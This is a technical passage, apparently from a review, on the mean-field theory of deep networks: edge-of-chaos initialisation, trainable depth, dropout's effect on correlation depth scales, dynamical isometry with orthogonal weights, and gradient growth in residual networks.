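Training combines the gradients of many examples, so the correlation between those gradients also matters. Under the independence assumption, the covariance between the gradients of two inputs is multiplied by $\chi_{c^*}$ at each layer going backwards. In the chaotic phase this covariance shrinks while the gradients themselves grow, so the gradients of different examples become almost uncorrelated in the early layers.

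### Gradients in networks of 240 layers

To test the recursion, Schoenholz and colleagues built random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and computed the gradient of a classification loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They varied $\sigma_w^2$ from 1 to 4. From layer to layer, the squared gradient shrank exponentially in the ordered phase and grew exponentially in the chaotic phase, over many orders of magnitude. The depth scale fitted to these curves matched $\xi_\nabla$ closely, except near the edge of chaos. This is a much stronger test than the fits to the maps, because real backpropagation uses the same weights in both directions.

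The paper attributes the mismatch near the edge mainly to finite width, and Caesar's calculation makes this plausible. At finite width $N$, the typical squared gradient changes by a slightly different factor per layer than the average theory gives. For tanh at $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, the correction to the logarithm of that factor is $-1.68/N$. A network with 300 neurons per layer and 240 layers, placed exactly on the infinite-width edge, should therefore lose about three quarters of its squared gradient. The depth scale measured there is finite, whereas the theory gives an infinite one.

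### Which networks train

Schoenholz and colleagues then proposed that a random network can train only if information about the input can pass forward through it and information about the gradient can pass back. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4 and $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and RMSProp, a variant that rescales the step for each weight.

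The maximum depth at which networks trained varied with the weight variance and was greatest near the edge of chaos. It followed $\xi_c$, and networks appeared trainable up to a depth of about $6\xi_c$. The paper does not explain the factor of six. It reports no obvious dependence of this limit on the dataset, training time or optimiser, and concludes that the limit is universal.

The shape of the trainable region has held up better than the factor of 6. In *Mean Field Theory for Deep Dropout Networks*, Huang, Xu and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with the same learning rates and 2,000 training steps, and found that $6\xi_c$ underestimated the trainable depth. Their best fit without dropout was $12\xi_\nabla$. On the ordered side, this doubles the old rule, since the two scales are equal there. On the chaotic side, it replaces the scale for correlations with the scale for exploding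 gradients, where $12\xi_c$ would have overestimated the trainable depth. At $\sigma_w^2=4$, $6\xi_c$ and $12\xi_\nabla$ both give about 41 layers, so results there cannot distinguish the two rules.

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a reason to measure depth in units of $\xi_c$. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a gradient step on one training example changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network this matrix stays fixed during training. Its largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and at that rate its smallest eigenvalue determines how long the slowest part of the task takes to learn. In the ordered phase, deep networks treat all inputs nearly alike, so all entries of the matrix approach the same number. One eigenvalue stays large and the rest shrink like $l\,\chi_1^l$. The training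 time therefore grows roughly like $e^{l/\xi_c}/l$. At $\chi_1=0.9$, going from 57 to 114 layers multiplies the training time by about 200.

If this is right, the multiple of $\xi_c$ cannot be constant, because ten times as many training steps should add about $\ln 10\approx2.3$ depth scales to the trainable depth. The 2017 results fit this pattern. Schoenholz and colleagues chose six from a plot of MNIST training after 200 steps, and Huang and colleagues point out that the trainable region already extended past $6\xi_c$ in the original plots for 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 14,000 steps on MNIST. The logarithm does not account for the whole change from 6 to 12, but it suggests that the choice of six depended largely on when training stopped.

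On the chaotic side the kernel has no such spread of eigenvalues, and an infinitely wide network can fit its training data at any depth, though it fails on new data. But the largest usable learning rate falls by a factor of about $\chi_1$ with every layer. The learning rates of $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$ used in experiments soon exceed this limit as depth increases, which would explain why the border on this side follows $\xi_\nabla$.

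Initialising on the edge, where $\xi_c$ diverges, looks necessary for training very deep plain networks but not sufficient. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) trained tanh networks with 100 layers of 784 neurons at many points along the edge. At a typical learning rate of about $10^{-3}$, accuracy on MNIST fell once $\sigma_w^2$ exceeded about 2.5, and with smaller learning rates the drop came at larger weight variances. They attribute the drop to saturation, because more neurons sit on the flat parts of tanh further along the edge. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that points on the edge are poorly trainable unless the bias variance is very small. The faster merging of inputs at large $q^*$ is consistent with these results.

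### Why dropout removes the edge of chaos

Dropout is a method for reducing overfitting that sets a random selection of neuron outputs to zero at each training step. Schoenholz and colleagues use $\rho$ for the probability of *keeping* a neuron, though they call it the "dropout rate", so their $\rho=0.99$ removes one neuron in a hundred. Here $\rho$ no longer means $1-c$. Dropout divides the remaining outputs by $\rho$ to keep the average input to the next layer unchanged.

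Dropout affects lengths and covariances differently. For one input, a neuron's squared output gains a factor of $1/\rho$ on average, since it survives with probability $\rho$ and is then multiplied by $1/\rho^2$. The length map becomes

$$\bar q^{\,l}=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\rho}\int Dz\,\phi\!\left(\sqrt{\bar q^{\,l-1}}z\right)^2+\sigma_b^2 .$$

For two inputs with independent selections, both outputs survive with probability $\rho^2$, which exactly cancels the $1/\rho^2$. The formula for the covariance does not change. Dividing it by the larger length gives a correlation map that takes $c=1$ not to 1 but to $1-h$, where

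$$h=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho\,\bar q^*}\,\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi\!\left(\sqrt{\bar q^*}z\right)^2 .$$

This is positive for any $\rho$ below 1. Even the same image sent through the network twice gives two different signals, because different neurons are dropped each time. So $c=1$ is no longer a fixed point, there is no sharp boundary between order and chaos, and $\xi_c$ stays finite at every weight variance. If both inputs lost the same neurons, $c=1$ would remain a fixed point.

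In the experiments, dropping out even 1 percent of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Dropout also lets researchers separate two explanations for failed training, because the gradients can keep a stable size while the correlation between inputs still decays. Schoenholz and colleagues found that $\xi_c$ predicted the trainable region well. Huang and colleagues found that both $\xi_c$ and $\xi_\nabla$ matter, with the trainable depth limited to 12 times the smaller of the two.

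Huang and colleagues also tested the gradient independence assumption under dropout. The predicted decay held for a single input, but for two inputs the measured covariance between gradients followed $\chi_1$ instead of $\chi_{c^*}$ beyond the last few layers. This may be partly because they took the absolute value of the covariance in each network before averaging. Random fluctuations around a tiny mean then no longer cancel, and the size of those fluctuations depends on the size of the gradients, which follows $\chi_1$.

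### Scaling laws for weak dropout

How short does $\xi_c$ become? Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, answers this near the former edge of chaos. Let $m=1-c^*$ be the difference at which two inputs settle. For a smooth activation function, one layer takes $m$ to $h+\chi_1 m-\kappa m^2$, with $\chi_1$ and $\kappa$ now evaluated at the new length. Setting $\chi_1=1$ and requiring that $m$ stay the same gives

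$$m=\sqrt{h/\kappa},\qquad \chi_{c^*}\approx1-2\sqrt{\kappa h},\qquad \xi_c\approx\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\kappa h}} .$$

For tanh at $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, removing 1 percent of the neurons gives $h\approx0.009$ and a depth scale of roughly 13 layers. Six to twelve times that is about 80 to 160 layers, which is consistent with the observed limit of 100.

ReLU's kink replaces the $m^2$ term with $m^{3/2}$, so the same calculation gives $m\propto h^{2/3}$ and $\xi_c\propto h^{-1/3}$. Doubling the depth scale therefore requires cutting the dropout rate to an eighth of its value for ReLU, compared with a quarter for a smooth function. ReLU also starts from a worse position, since with 1 percent dropout and $\sigma_w^2=2$ its correlation settles near 0.90 and $\xi_c$ is only about 6 layers.

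Away from $\chi_1=1$, the smooth formula becomes $1/\xi_c\approx\sqrt{(\chi_1-1)^2+4\kappa h}$. Further tuning of the weights therefore barely increases $\xi_c$ once $|\chi_1-1|$ is small compared with $2\sqrt{\kappa h}$, which is about 0.08 in the tanh example. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019) similarly questions the value of careful tuning in ReLU networks, because near the critical weight variance, signals overflow or underflow only at depths greater than those of most networks in practical use.

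Each layer adds an amount proportional to $\sqrt{h}$ to the decay, so doubling $h$ in half the layers and removing dropout from the rest lowers the total by a factor of $\sqrt2$. This favours concentrating dropout in a few layers but does not determine which ones. Fernandez Sarmiento chooses the earliest for a separate reason, that a disturbance near the input affects more of the network. In a six-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, moving a block of three layers with 20 percent dropout from the input end to the output end raised the mean test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 39.5 percent. This experiment supports placing dropout early more than it supports the scaling laws, which the paper checks by iterating the mean field equations.

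### Limits of the 2017 theory

Schoenholz and colleagues restricted their results to bounded activation functions, for which the length map always has a fixed point. With ReLU, the length diverges when $\sigma_w^2$ exceeds 2. Below that value, the length map and the correlation map both have slope $\sigma_w^2/2$ at their fixed points, so $\xi_q$ grows together with $\xi_c$, and we can no longer assume that the length has settled while the correlation is still changing.

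The derivation also requires every neuron to have its own independent weights. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image. This correlates the pre-activations at different positions, and the equations for $q$ and $c$ omit these correlations.

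## Fully connected networks: the singular values of the Jacobian

On the edge of chaos, the squared size of a gradient stays constant from layer to layer on average, but the gradient can still grow enormously in some directions and shrink to almost nothing in others. The network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, determines how much this growth varies between directions.

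### The Jacobian as a product

A small change to the input of layer $l$ first passes through the weight matrix $W^l$. Each neuron then multiplies what it receives by the slope of its activation function, $\phi'(h_i^l)$. If $D^l$ is the diagonal matrix of these slopes, the chain rule gives

$$J=D^LW^L\,D^{L-1}W^{L-1}\cdots D^1W^1 .$$

The Jacobian $J$ turns a small sphere of input changes into an ellipsoid, and its singular values $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the factors by which it stretches the sphere along the ellipsoid's axes. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transpose of $J$, which has the same singular values, so the same stretching factors apply to gradients.

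The mean of the $s_i^2$ is $\chi_1^L$, which equals 1 on the edge of chaos. But a matrix that stretches half the directions by a factor of 1.41 and shrinks the other half to a tenth also has a mean $s_i^2$ of about 1. This unevenness slows training, because the most amplified directions limit the learning rate for the others.

Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values are close to 1. The idea comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which found that the learning time of linear networks, which have no activation function, does not depend on depth if the initial weight matrices are orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation or reflection, so it preserves every length and angle. The scaled version used here satisfies $W^TW=\sigma_w^2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

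The entries of a random orthogonal matrix also have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, though they are not quite independent. Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, show that the recursion for lengths and covariances in wide networks is the same as for Gaussian weights. The edge of chaos is therefore in the same place, and any difference between the two kinds of weights must come from something $q$, $c$ and $\chi_1$ do not measure.

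### How the spread builds up

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) calculates the whole distribution of singular values for several kinds of network. It uses free probability, a branch of mathematics that extends the idea of independence from random numbers to large random matrices. Roughly, two large matrices are free if the axes of one have a random orientation relative to the axes of the other. The eigenvalues of their product then depend only on the eigenvalues of each factor.

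The calculation uses a function called the S-transform, which is computed from the moments of a matrix's eigenvalues (their mean, mean square and so on). The S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms. The eigenvalues of $JJ^T$ are the $s_i^2$, and their moments are traces, which stay the same when the last factor in a product moves to the front. This makes it possible to separate the slopes from the weights:

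$$S_{JJ^T}=\left(S_{D^2}\,S_{W^TW}\right)^L .$$

For eigenvalues with mean $m$ and relative variance $v$ (the variance divided by $m^2$), the S-transform begins

$$S(z)=\frac1m\left(1-v\,z+\dots\right).$$

When such series are multiplied, the means multiply and the relative variances add. Every layer therefore contributes one amount for its slopes and another for its weights. On the edge of chaos, where the mean is 1, the variance of the squared singular values is

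$$\sigma^2_{JJ^T}=L\left(\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1^2}-1+v_W\right),\qquad \mu_k=\int Dz\,\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}z\right)^{2k},$$

where $v_W$ is 1 for Gaussian weights and 0 for orthogonal ones. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derived this formula for general activation functions.

Random rotations between layers keep the growth of the variance linear in depth. Suppose instead that each direction stayed on its own axis and every layer multiplied its squared length by 0 or 2 with equal probability. After ten layers, about one direction in 1,024 would have a squared singular value of 1,024 and the rest would have zero, giving a variance of 1,023. With the random rotations, the variance is only 10.

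Both papers assumed that the matrices are free. This needs proof because the slopes in $D^l$ depend on the weights in $W^l$ through the pre-activations. Collins and Hayase (2021), in *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*, proved it for orthogonal weights. They multiply each weight matrix by a random orthogonal matrix that leaves the layer's signal unchanged. The network's output stays the same, so they can replace the weights in the Jacobian with new ones that are independent of the slopes.

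### Three cases

In a linear network every slope is 1, so $\mu_1=\mu_2=1$ and only the weights contribute. With Gaussian weights the variance is $L$. The largest squared singular value is $(L+1)^{L+1}/L^L$, which is close to $eL$ in a deep network. After 100 layers the most amplified direction has grown by a factor of about 16.5, while most of the other singular values have moved towards zero. (The 2017 paper states that the largest singular value grows linearly with depth, but its equations give linear growth for the square.)

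In a linear network with orthogonal weights, the Jacobian is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its singular values are therefore all exactly 1 at any depth, and their variance is 0.

In a ReLU network, half the slopes are 1 and half are 0, so $\mu_1=\mu_2=1/2$. The slopes therefore add 1 per layer to the variance, which is $L$ with orthogonal weights and $2L$ with Gaussian ones. This makes an orthogonal ReLU network about as badly conditioned as a linear network with Gaussian weights, and its largest singular value after 100 layers is almost the same, about 16.4. According to Pennington and colleagues, this explains why some earlier experiments had found only a slight benefit from orthogonal weights.

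### Why tanh can do what ReLU cannot

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls away on both sides. When $q^*$ is small, nearly all pre-activations are close to zero and nearly all slopes are close to 1. Expanding $\phi'(h)^2\approx1-2h^2$ gives a relative variance of about $8q^{*2}$ for the squared slopes, so with orthogonal weights

$$\sigma^2_{JJ^T}\approx 8\,L\,q^{*2}.$$

Moving along the edge of chaos towards $\sigma_w^2=1$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$ shrinks $q^*$ towards zero. Halving $q^*$ cuts the variance to a quarter, so a tanh network can approach dynamical isometry at any chosen depth.

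ReLU has no such setting because its kink is at zero, where the pre-activations are centred, so half the slopes are 0 at every length. In 2018 Pennington and colleagues showed that a ReLU shifted to be linear around zero can achieve dynamical isometry, and so can a smoothed version.

None of these activation functions gives isometry with Gaussian weights. The weights alone contribute $L$, and the slopes cannot cancel this because their contribution is a relative variance, which cannot be negative.

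If $q^*$ shrinks with depth so that the variance stays fixed, the whole distribution of singular values approaches a limit that depends only on how the slopes are distributed when $q^*$ is small. For smooth activation functions and a variance of 1/4, all singular values lie between 0.57 and 1.56, however deep the network is. For piecewise linear activation functions, some neurons have a slope of exactly 0, and the limit has a spike at 1.13, with the remaining singular values below 0.82.

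Small pre-activations make each layer almost linear. At $q^*=0.026$ a typical pre-activation is about 0.16, where tanh differs from the identity by less than 1 percent. This near-linearity brings the network close to isometry, but it also removes most of the bending that Poole and colleagues saw as a source of expressive power, at least until training changes the weights.

### The training experiments

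To test whether isometry speeds up learning, Pennington and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers and 400 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10. All of them started on the edge of chaos. There were two tanh networks, with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$ and $\sigma_w^2=2$, and a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$, each with both kinds of weights. The formula gives these variances for their squared singular values:

| Network | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
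|---|---|---|
| tanh, $\sigma_w^2=1.05$ | 0.9 | 201 |
| tanh, $\sigma_w^2=2$ | 98 | 298 |
| ReLU, $\sigma_w^2=2$ | 200 | 400 |

Orthogonal weights should therefore make a large difference in the first network and a much smaller one in the other two, which is what the experiments found. The researchers trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 1,000 images, searched for the best learning rate in each case, and averaged over 30 random initialisations. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, momentum, RMSProp and Adam. With every optimiser, the orthogonal tanh network with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$ learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU network. In that tanh network, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights mattered much more than the choice of optimiser.

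Only part of the "orders of magnitude" should be attributed to isometry. Two perpendicular inputs to a 200-layer ReLU network end up with a correlation of about 0.999, while in the tanh network with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$ their correlation stays below 0.2. The ReLU network thus has a second handicap, unrelated to the spread of singular values. Comparing orthogonal and Gaussian weights in the same tanh network isolates the effect of isometry better, because both have the same length and correlation maps.

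Further experiments measured how many steps orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach 25 percent accuracy (guessing gives 10 percent). At $q^*=0.025$, the best learning rate fell in proportion to $1/L$ and the number of steps grew only like $\sqrt L$. At a fixed depth of 200, smaller values of $q^*$ allowed larger learning rates and faster training.

However, measurements of the singular values during training showed that a small but nonzero $q^*$ preserved isometry longest. Learning speed and test accuracy also peaked at a nonzero $q^*$, so perfect isometry at the start was not the best choice.

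### Why the benefit depends on width

Guillen and Gerken (2026) point out in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* that the neural tangent kernel is the same for orthogonal and Gaussian weights at infinite width. This kernel governs training at small learning rates, so the two kinds of network should then learn the same way, even though their Jacobians have very different singular values.

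The two results are compatible because a gradient rarely points along a single singular vector of the Jacobian. For a random direction, the squared stretching factor is a weighted average over all $N$ squared singular values. Its variance is about $2\sigma^2_{JJ^T}/N$, or $2L/N$ in a linear network with Gaussian weights. With 400 neurons per layer, the variance is 1 at 200 layers and 0.025 at 5 layers. The spread of the singular values therefore has little effect on a typical gradient unless the depth is comparable to the width, as it was in the 2017 experiments.

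Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, proved a result of this kind for the whole of training. With orthogonal weights, the width that a linear network needs for fast convergence depends on the data but not on the depth $L$. At the best learning rate their theorem allows, the loss falls about as fast as in ordinary linear regression. With Gaussian weights, the width must grow almost in proportion to $L$. If it grows more slowly, like $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some positive $\gamma$, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays within 20 percent of the loss of a network that always outputs zero, for a number of steps exponential in $L^\gamma$.

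The failure comes from the difference between an average and a typical value. A Gaussian layer preserves the squared length of a signal on average, but the logarithm of the squared length falls by about $1/N$ per layer. After 1,000 layers of 50 neurons, a typical squared length has shrunk by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. A few very large values keep the average at 1. Orthogonal layers preserve every length exactly, and Hu and colleagues show that products of the weight matrices stay close to isometric throughout training.

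For nonlinear networks, the theory so far covers mainly the start of training. Day and colleagues calculated how much signals fluctuate from one random draw of the weights to another. Their results imply that in ReLU networks the relative variance of the length grows by $3/N$ per layer with orthogonal weights and $5/N$ with Gaussian ones. In tanh networks with $\sigma_w^2=1$ and no biases, this variance grows with depth for Gaussian weights but not, to leading order in $1/N$, for orthogonal ones. In simulations with orthogonal weights, the fluctuations of the tangent kernel levelled off at a depth of about 20. Guillen and Gerken later derived recursions that explain this levelling-off and confirmed them in simulated tanh networks 50 neurons wide.

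### What orthogonal weights are worth in practice

Day and colleagues also trained tanh networks with 1 to 50 hidden layers, using widths of 30 and 100 on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the test loss of Gaussian networks kept rising with depth, while that of orthogonal networks changed little beyond about 20 layers. Orthogonal networks had a consistent but small advantage of a few percent in test loss and a modest factor in training time. At width 30, the best networks had 3 hidden layers on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10, and at those depths the two initialisations performed almost equally well. Day and colleagues concluded that the practical benefit of orthogonal weights, or of much deeper networks, was unclear.

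Orthogonality can also disappear during training. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) tried orthogonal initialisation in predictive coding networks, which adjust the activity of their neurons before each weight update. It worked less well than another method of scaling the network, probably because training destroyed the orthogonality. A penalty could keep the weights orthogonal, but it would add another setting to tune.

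Generating orthogonal matrices also takes more computation, which grows like $N^3$ per layer compared with $N^2$ for Gaussian ones. Xavier initialisation and the ReLU recipe remain the usual choices in standard software such as PyTorch, according to *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026). Modern networks depend less on their initial weights than the plain networks in these experiments, because most have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

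## Residual networks

A residual layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. If $x^{l-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, the layer computes some function $F^l$ of it, called the branch, and passes on

$$x^l=x^{l-1}+F^l(x^{l-1}).$$

The direct route for $x^{l-1}$ is called the skip connection, and the running sum $x^l$ is called the residual stream. In principle, a 30-layer network can do as well as a 14-layer one if its extra layers copy their input. A plain layer has to learn to copy, but a residual layer copies whenever its branch outputs zero.

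### Two simplified models

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked out what the skip connection does to the mean field equations. They used two idealised networks, both of which compute pre-activations from the stream in the usual way:

$$h_i^l=\sum_jW_{ij}^l\,x_j^{l-1}+b_i^l .$$

The reduced network adds the neuron's output straight to the stream, $x_i^l=x_i^{l-1}+\phi(h_i^l)$. The full network first passes the outputs through a second set of weights and biases:

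$$x_i^l=x_i^{l-1}+\sum_jV_{ij}^l\,\phi(h_j^l)+a_i^l ,$$

where each $V_{ij}$ has variance $\sigma_v^2/N$ and each $a_i$ has variance $\sigma_a^2$.

The stream and the pre-activations now have different lengths. Write $p$ for the mean square of the stream and keep $q$ for the pre-activations. In a wide full network

$$q^l=\sigma_w^2\,p^{l-1}+\sigma_b^2,\qquad p^l=p^{l-1}+\sigma_v^2\int Dz\,\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^l}z\right)^2+\sigma_a^2 .$$

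The cross term between the old stream and the branch averages to zero because $V$ has mean zero and is independent of both, so the two contribute separately. The reduced network has no $V$, so its cross term vanishes only if $\phi$ is an odd function such as tanh. The same equations then hold with $\sigma_v^2=1$ and $\sigma_a^2=0$.

For two inputs, let $r$ be the mean product of their streams. The same argument gives

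$$r^l=r^{l-1}+\sigma_v^2\int Dz_1Dz_2\,\phi(u_1)\,\phi(u_2)+\sigma_a^2,\qquad c^l=\frac{\sigma_w^2\,r^{l-1}+\sigma_b^2}{q^l},$$

with $q^l$ and $c^l$ inside $u_1$ and $u_2$. Once the stream is large, the bias $\sigma_b^2$ hardly matters and $c$ is also the correlation of the streams, $r/p$.

A gradient travels back along both routes. The skip connection returns it unchanged, and the branch multiplies its mean square by $\sigma_v^2$, by the average of $\phi'^2$ and by $\sigma_w^2$. Under the gradient independence assumption the cross term again averages to zero, so the mean squared gradient with respect to the stream grows, per layer going backwards, by a factor of

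$$\chi_1^l=1+\sigma_v^2\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^l}z\right)^2 .$$

The second term cannot be negative, so this gradient cannot vanish. It also cannot stay constant unless the branch is switched off, so no choice of variances puts such a network exactly at $\chi_1=1$. The important quantity is the gradient's growth rate. In a plain tanh network, $q$ settles and $\chi_1$ becomes a fixed number, so the growth is exponential. In a residual network, $p$ increases in every layer, which raises $q$ and changes $\chi_1^l$.

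### Tanh: growth that slows down

When $q$ is large, most tanh outputs are close to −1 or 1. Each layer then adds about $\sigma_v^2+\sigma_a^2$ to $p$, the mean square of the stream, so $p$ grows linearly with depth.

This growth tames the gradient. Only neurons with pre-activations near zero still have an appreciable slope, and their share falls like $1/\sqrt q$. The average of $\phi'^2$ is about $0.53/\sqrt q$, so $\chi_1^l-1$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt l$. Adding up these small excesses over $L$ layers gives a total proportional to $\sqrt L$, and the squared gradient grows from the last layer to the first by roughly

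$$e^{A\sqrt L},\qquad A=\frac43\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{\sigma_v^2\,\sigma_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_a^2}} .$$

Quadrupling the depth doubles the exponent, whereas in a plain network the exponent would quadruple. The growth is still large, since this leading term gives a factor of about 40,000 over 100 layers in a reduced network with $\sigma_w=1$. Yang and Schoenholz found the formula very accurate from about 1,000 layers on, but with larger variances the gradient grew almost exponentially up to that depth. Most networks in use are shallower, so the recursion itself describes them better than the square-root law does.

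The correlation also approaches its fixed point more slowly. For large $q$, tanh acts like a function that returns only the sign of its input, and the mean product of two such signs is $(2/\pi)\arcsin c$. The correlation stops changing when the covariance that each layer adds, divided by the length it adds, equals the correlation already present:

$$c^*=\frac{\sigma_v^2\,\frac2\pi\arcsin c^*+\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_a^2}.$$

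After $l$ layers the stream is a sum of about $l$ contributions of equal size, so one more layer changes the average by only about $1/l$. The distance to $c^*$ therefore shrinks as a power of depth, $l^{-\delta}$, with

$$\delta=1-\frac2\pi\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^{*2}}}\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_a^2}.$$

The exponent $\delta$ is 0.36 without branch biases, where $c^*=0$, and approaches 0.5 as the biases dominate and $c^*$ approaches 1. Neither formula depends on the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$. With $\sigma_v^2=1.5$ and $\sigma_a^2=0.5$, the fixed point is 1/2 and $\delta\approx0.45$, so going ten times deeper reduces the remaining distance to the fixed point by a factor of only 2.8. Yang and Schoenholz simulated this case in networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, and the recursions matched the measured lengths and correlations over 200 layers.

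*Mean Field Residual Networks: On the Edge of Chaos* describes residual networks as hovering over the edge of chaos. A tanh residual network is more like a chaotic network whose rates of change shrink with depth, because the correlation $c=1$ between two inputs is unstable and the gradient keeps growing.

### ReLU: exponential growth, even gradients

ReLU does not saturate, so nothing slows the growth. The mean square of its outputs is $q/2$, and apart from the biases each layer multiplies $p$ by

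$$B=1+\frac{\sigma_v^2\sigma_w^2}{2}.$$

With $\sigma_w^2=1.69$ and $\sigma_v^2=1.5$ this factor is 2.27. Single-precision arithmetic can hold numbers up to about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and $2.27^l$ exceeds this after about 108 layers. Yang and Schoenholz saw their ReLU networks overflow at around 100 layers with these variances (around 90, according to one figure caption). A program that sums the squares of 1,000 neurons before averaging them would overflow about eight layers before $p$ itself does.

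The squared gradient with respect to the stream grows by the same factor $B$ per layer going backward. Weight gradients also contain the forward signal as a factor, so their squared size in layer $l$ is proportional to $B^{L-l}\cdot B^{l}=B^L$, which is the same in every layer. Yang and Schoenholz call this the best gradient preservation of all the models they studied. However, the size is constant only across the layers of one network. The common value $B^L$ still grows exponentially with the depth $L$, and bias gradients, which contain no forward signal, differ exponentially between layers.

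Without biases, the correlation follows the map of a plain ReLU network, except that each step is smaller by a factor of $(B-1)/B$, which is 0.56 in the example. Two perpendicular inputs reach a correlation of about 0.99 after 100 layers, compared with 0.996 in the plain network, and $1-c$ still falls like $1/l^2$. The distance between the inputs still grows, because its square is proportional to $(1-c)\,p$ and $p$ grows much faster than $1-c$ shrinks.

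### What predicted accuracy on MNIST

Yang and Schoenholz then trained grids of these networks on MNIST, varying the depth and one other setting at a time. In tanh networks, the best $\sigma_w$ fell as depth increased. The exponent $A\sqrt L$ is proportional to $\sigma_w\sqrt L$, so networks with equal gradient growth lie on curves where $\sigma_w^2L$ is constant. The largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy followed such a curve, with $\sigma_w^2L=170$ in the reduced network and 145 in the full one. For the reduced network, $\sigma_w^2$ is therefore 1.7 at 100 layers and 0.85 at 200. To leading order, the squared gradient grows about a millionfold in each network on this curve, so the networks trained well despite substantial gradient explosion.

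A second tanh experiment varied $\sigma_a^2/\sigma_v^2$, which moves $c^*$, while holding $A$ fixed. Accuracy peaked at about the same depth whatever the ratio. This is good evidence that gradient growth, not the correlation, determined which tanh networks trained well. Accuracy also rose slightly with the ratio, which the paper does not explain.

ReLU networks, by contrast, did best just below the depth at which they overflowed, where gradient growth was largest. Yang and Schoenholz attribute this to the distance between inputs, which is also largest there. The ReLU grid alone cannot establish that, because distance, length and gradient all grow at nearly the same rate. Their stronger evidence comes from networks that raise the ReLU output to a power $k$ below 1. Each layer then adds an amount proportional to $p^k$, so $p$ grows only like $l^{1/(1-k)}$, and the gradient grows as a different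 power of $l$. Curves of equal distance between inputs matched the accuracies, but curves of equal gradient growth did not. The correlation $c$ did not predict accuracy in any of the experiments, whereas in the plain networks of Schoenholz and colleagues its depth scale marked the limit of training.

These results imply that neither Xavier initialisation nor the ReLU recipe can be the best choice for a residual network, since both ignore depth. Yang and Schoenholz caution that their models have no convolutions or batch normalisation, so the conclusions may not hold for the residual networks used in practice.

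### Shrinking the branch as the network deepens

A simple way to make the variance depend on depth is to divide the variance of the branch by $L$, or equivalently to multiply its output by $1/\sqrt L$. In the ReLU example the total growth becomes

$$\left(1+\frac{1.27}{L}\right)^L\approx e^{1.27}\approx3.6$$

at any large depth, where it had been $2.27^L$.

Hayou, Clerico and colleagues (2020), in *Stable ResNet*, turned this into a general condition. They multiply the branch of layer $l$ by a factor $\lambda_l$ and show, for ReLU networks with one weight matrix per branch, that the expected squared gradient is at most a constant times

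$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l^2\right).$$

The gradient therefore stays bounded if the sum of the $\lambda_l^2$ is bounded. Setting every $\lambda_l$ to $1/\sqrt L$ makes the sum 1. Factors that decrease along the network also work, for instance $\lambda_l=1/(\sqrt l\,\log(l+1))$. If all the factors stay above a fixed positive number, the gradient grows exponentially.

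With the uniform factor, each layer changes the covariance so little that a deep network follows a differential equation in $t=l/L$, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Without biases, the equation for the correlation is

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-c^2}-c\arccos c\right).$$

The bracketed term is the same as in the plain ReLU map. At $\sigma_w^2=2$, two perpendicular inputs end with a correlation of about 0.25, whether the network has a hundred layers or a million. Without the scaling factor, their correlation tends to 1 as depth grows. Hayou and colleagues also prove that the limiting kernel remains universal, which means that functions built from it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. In an unscaled network, the correlation kernel tends to a constant, so functions built from it can only be constant.

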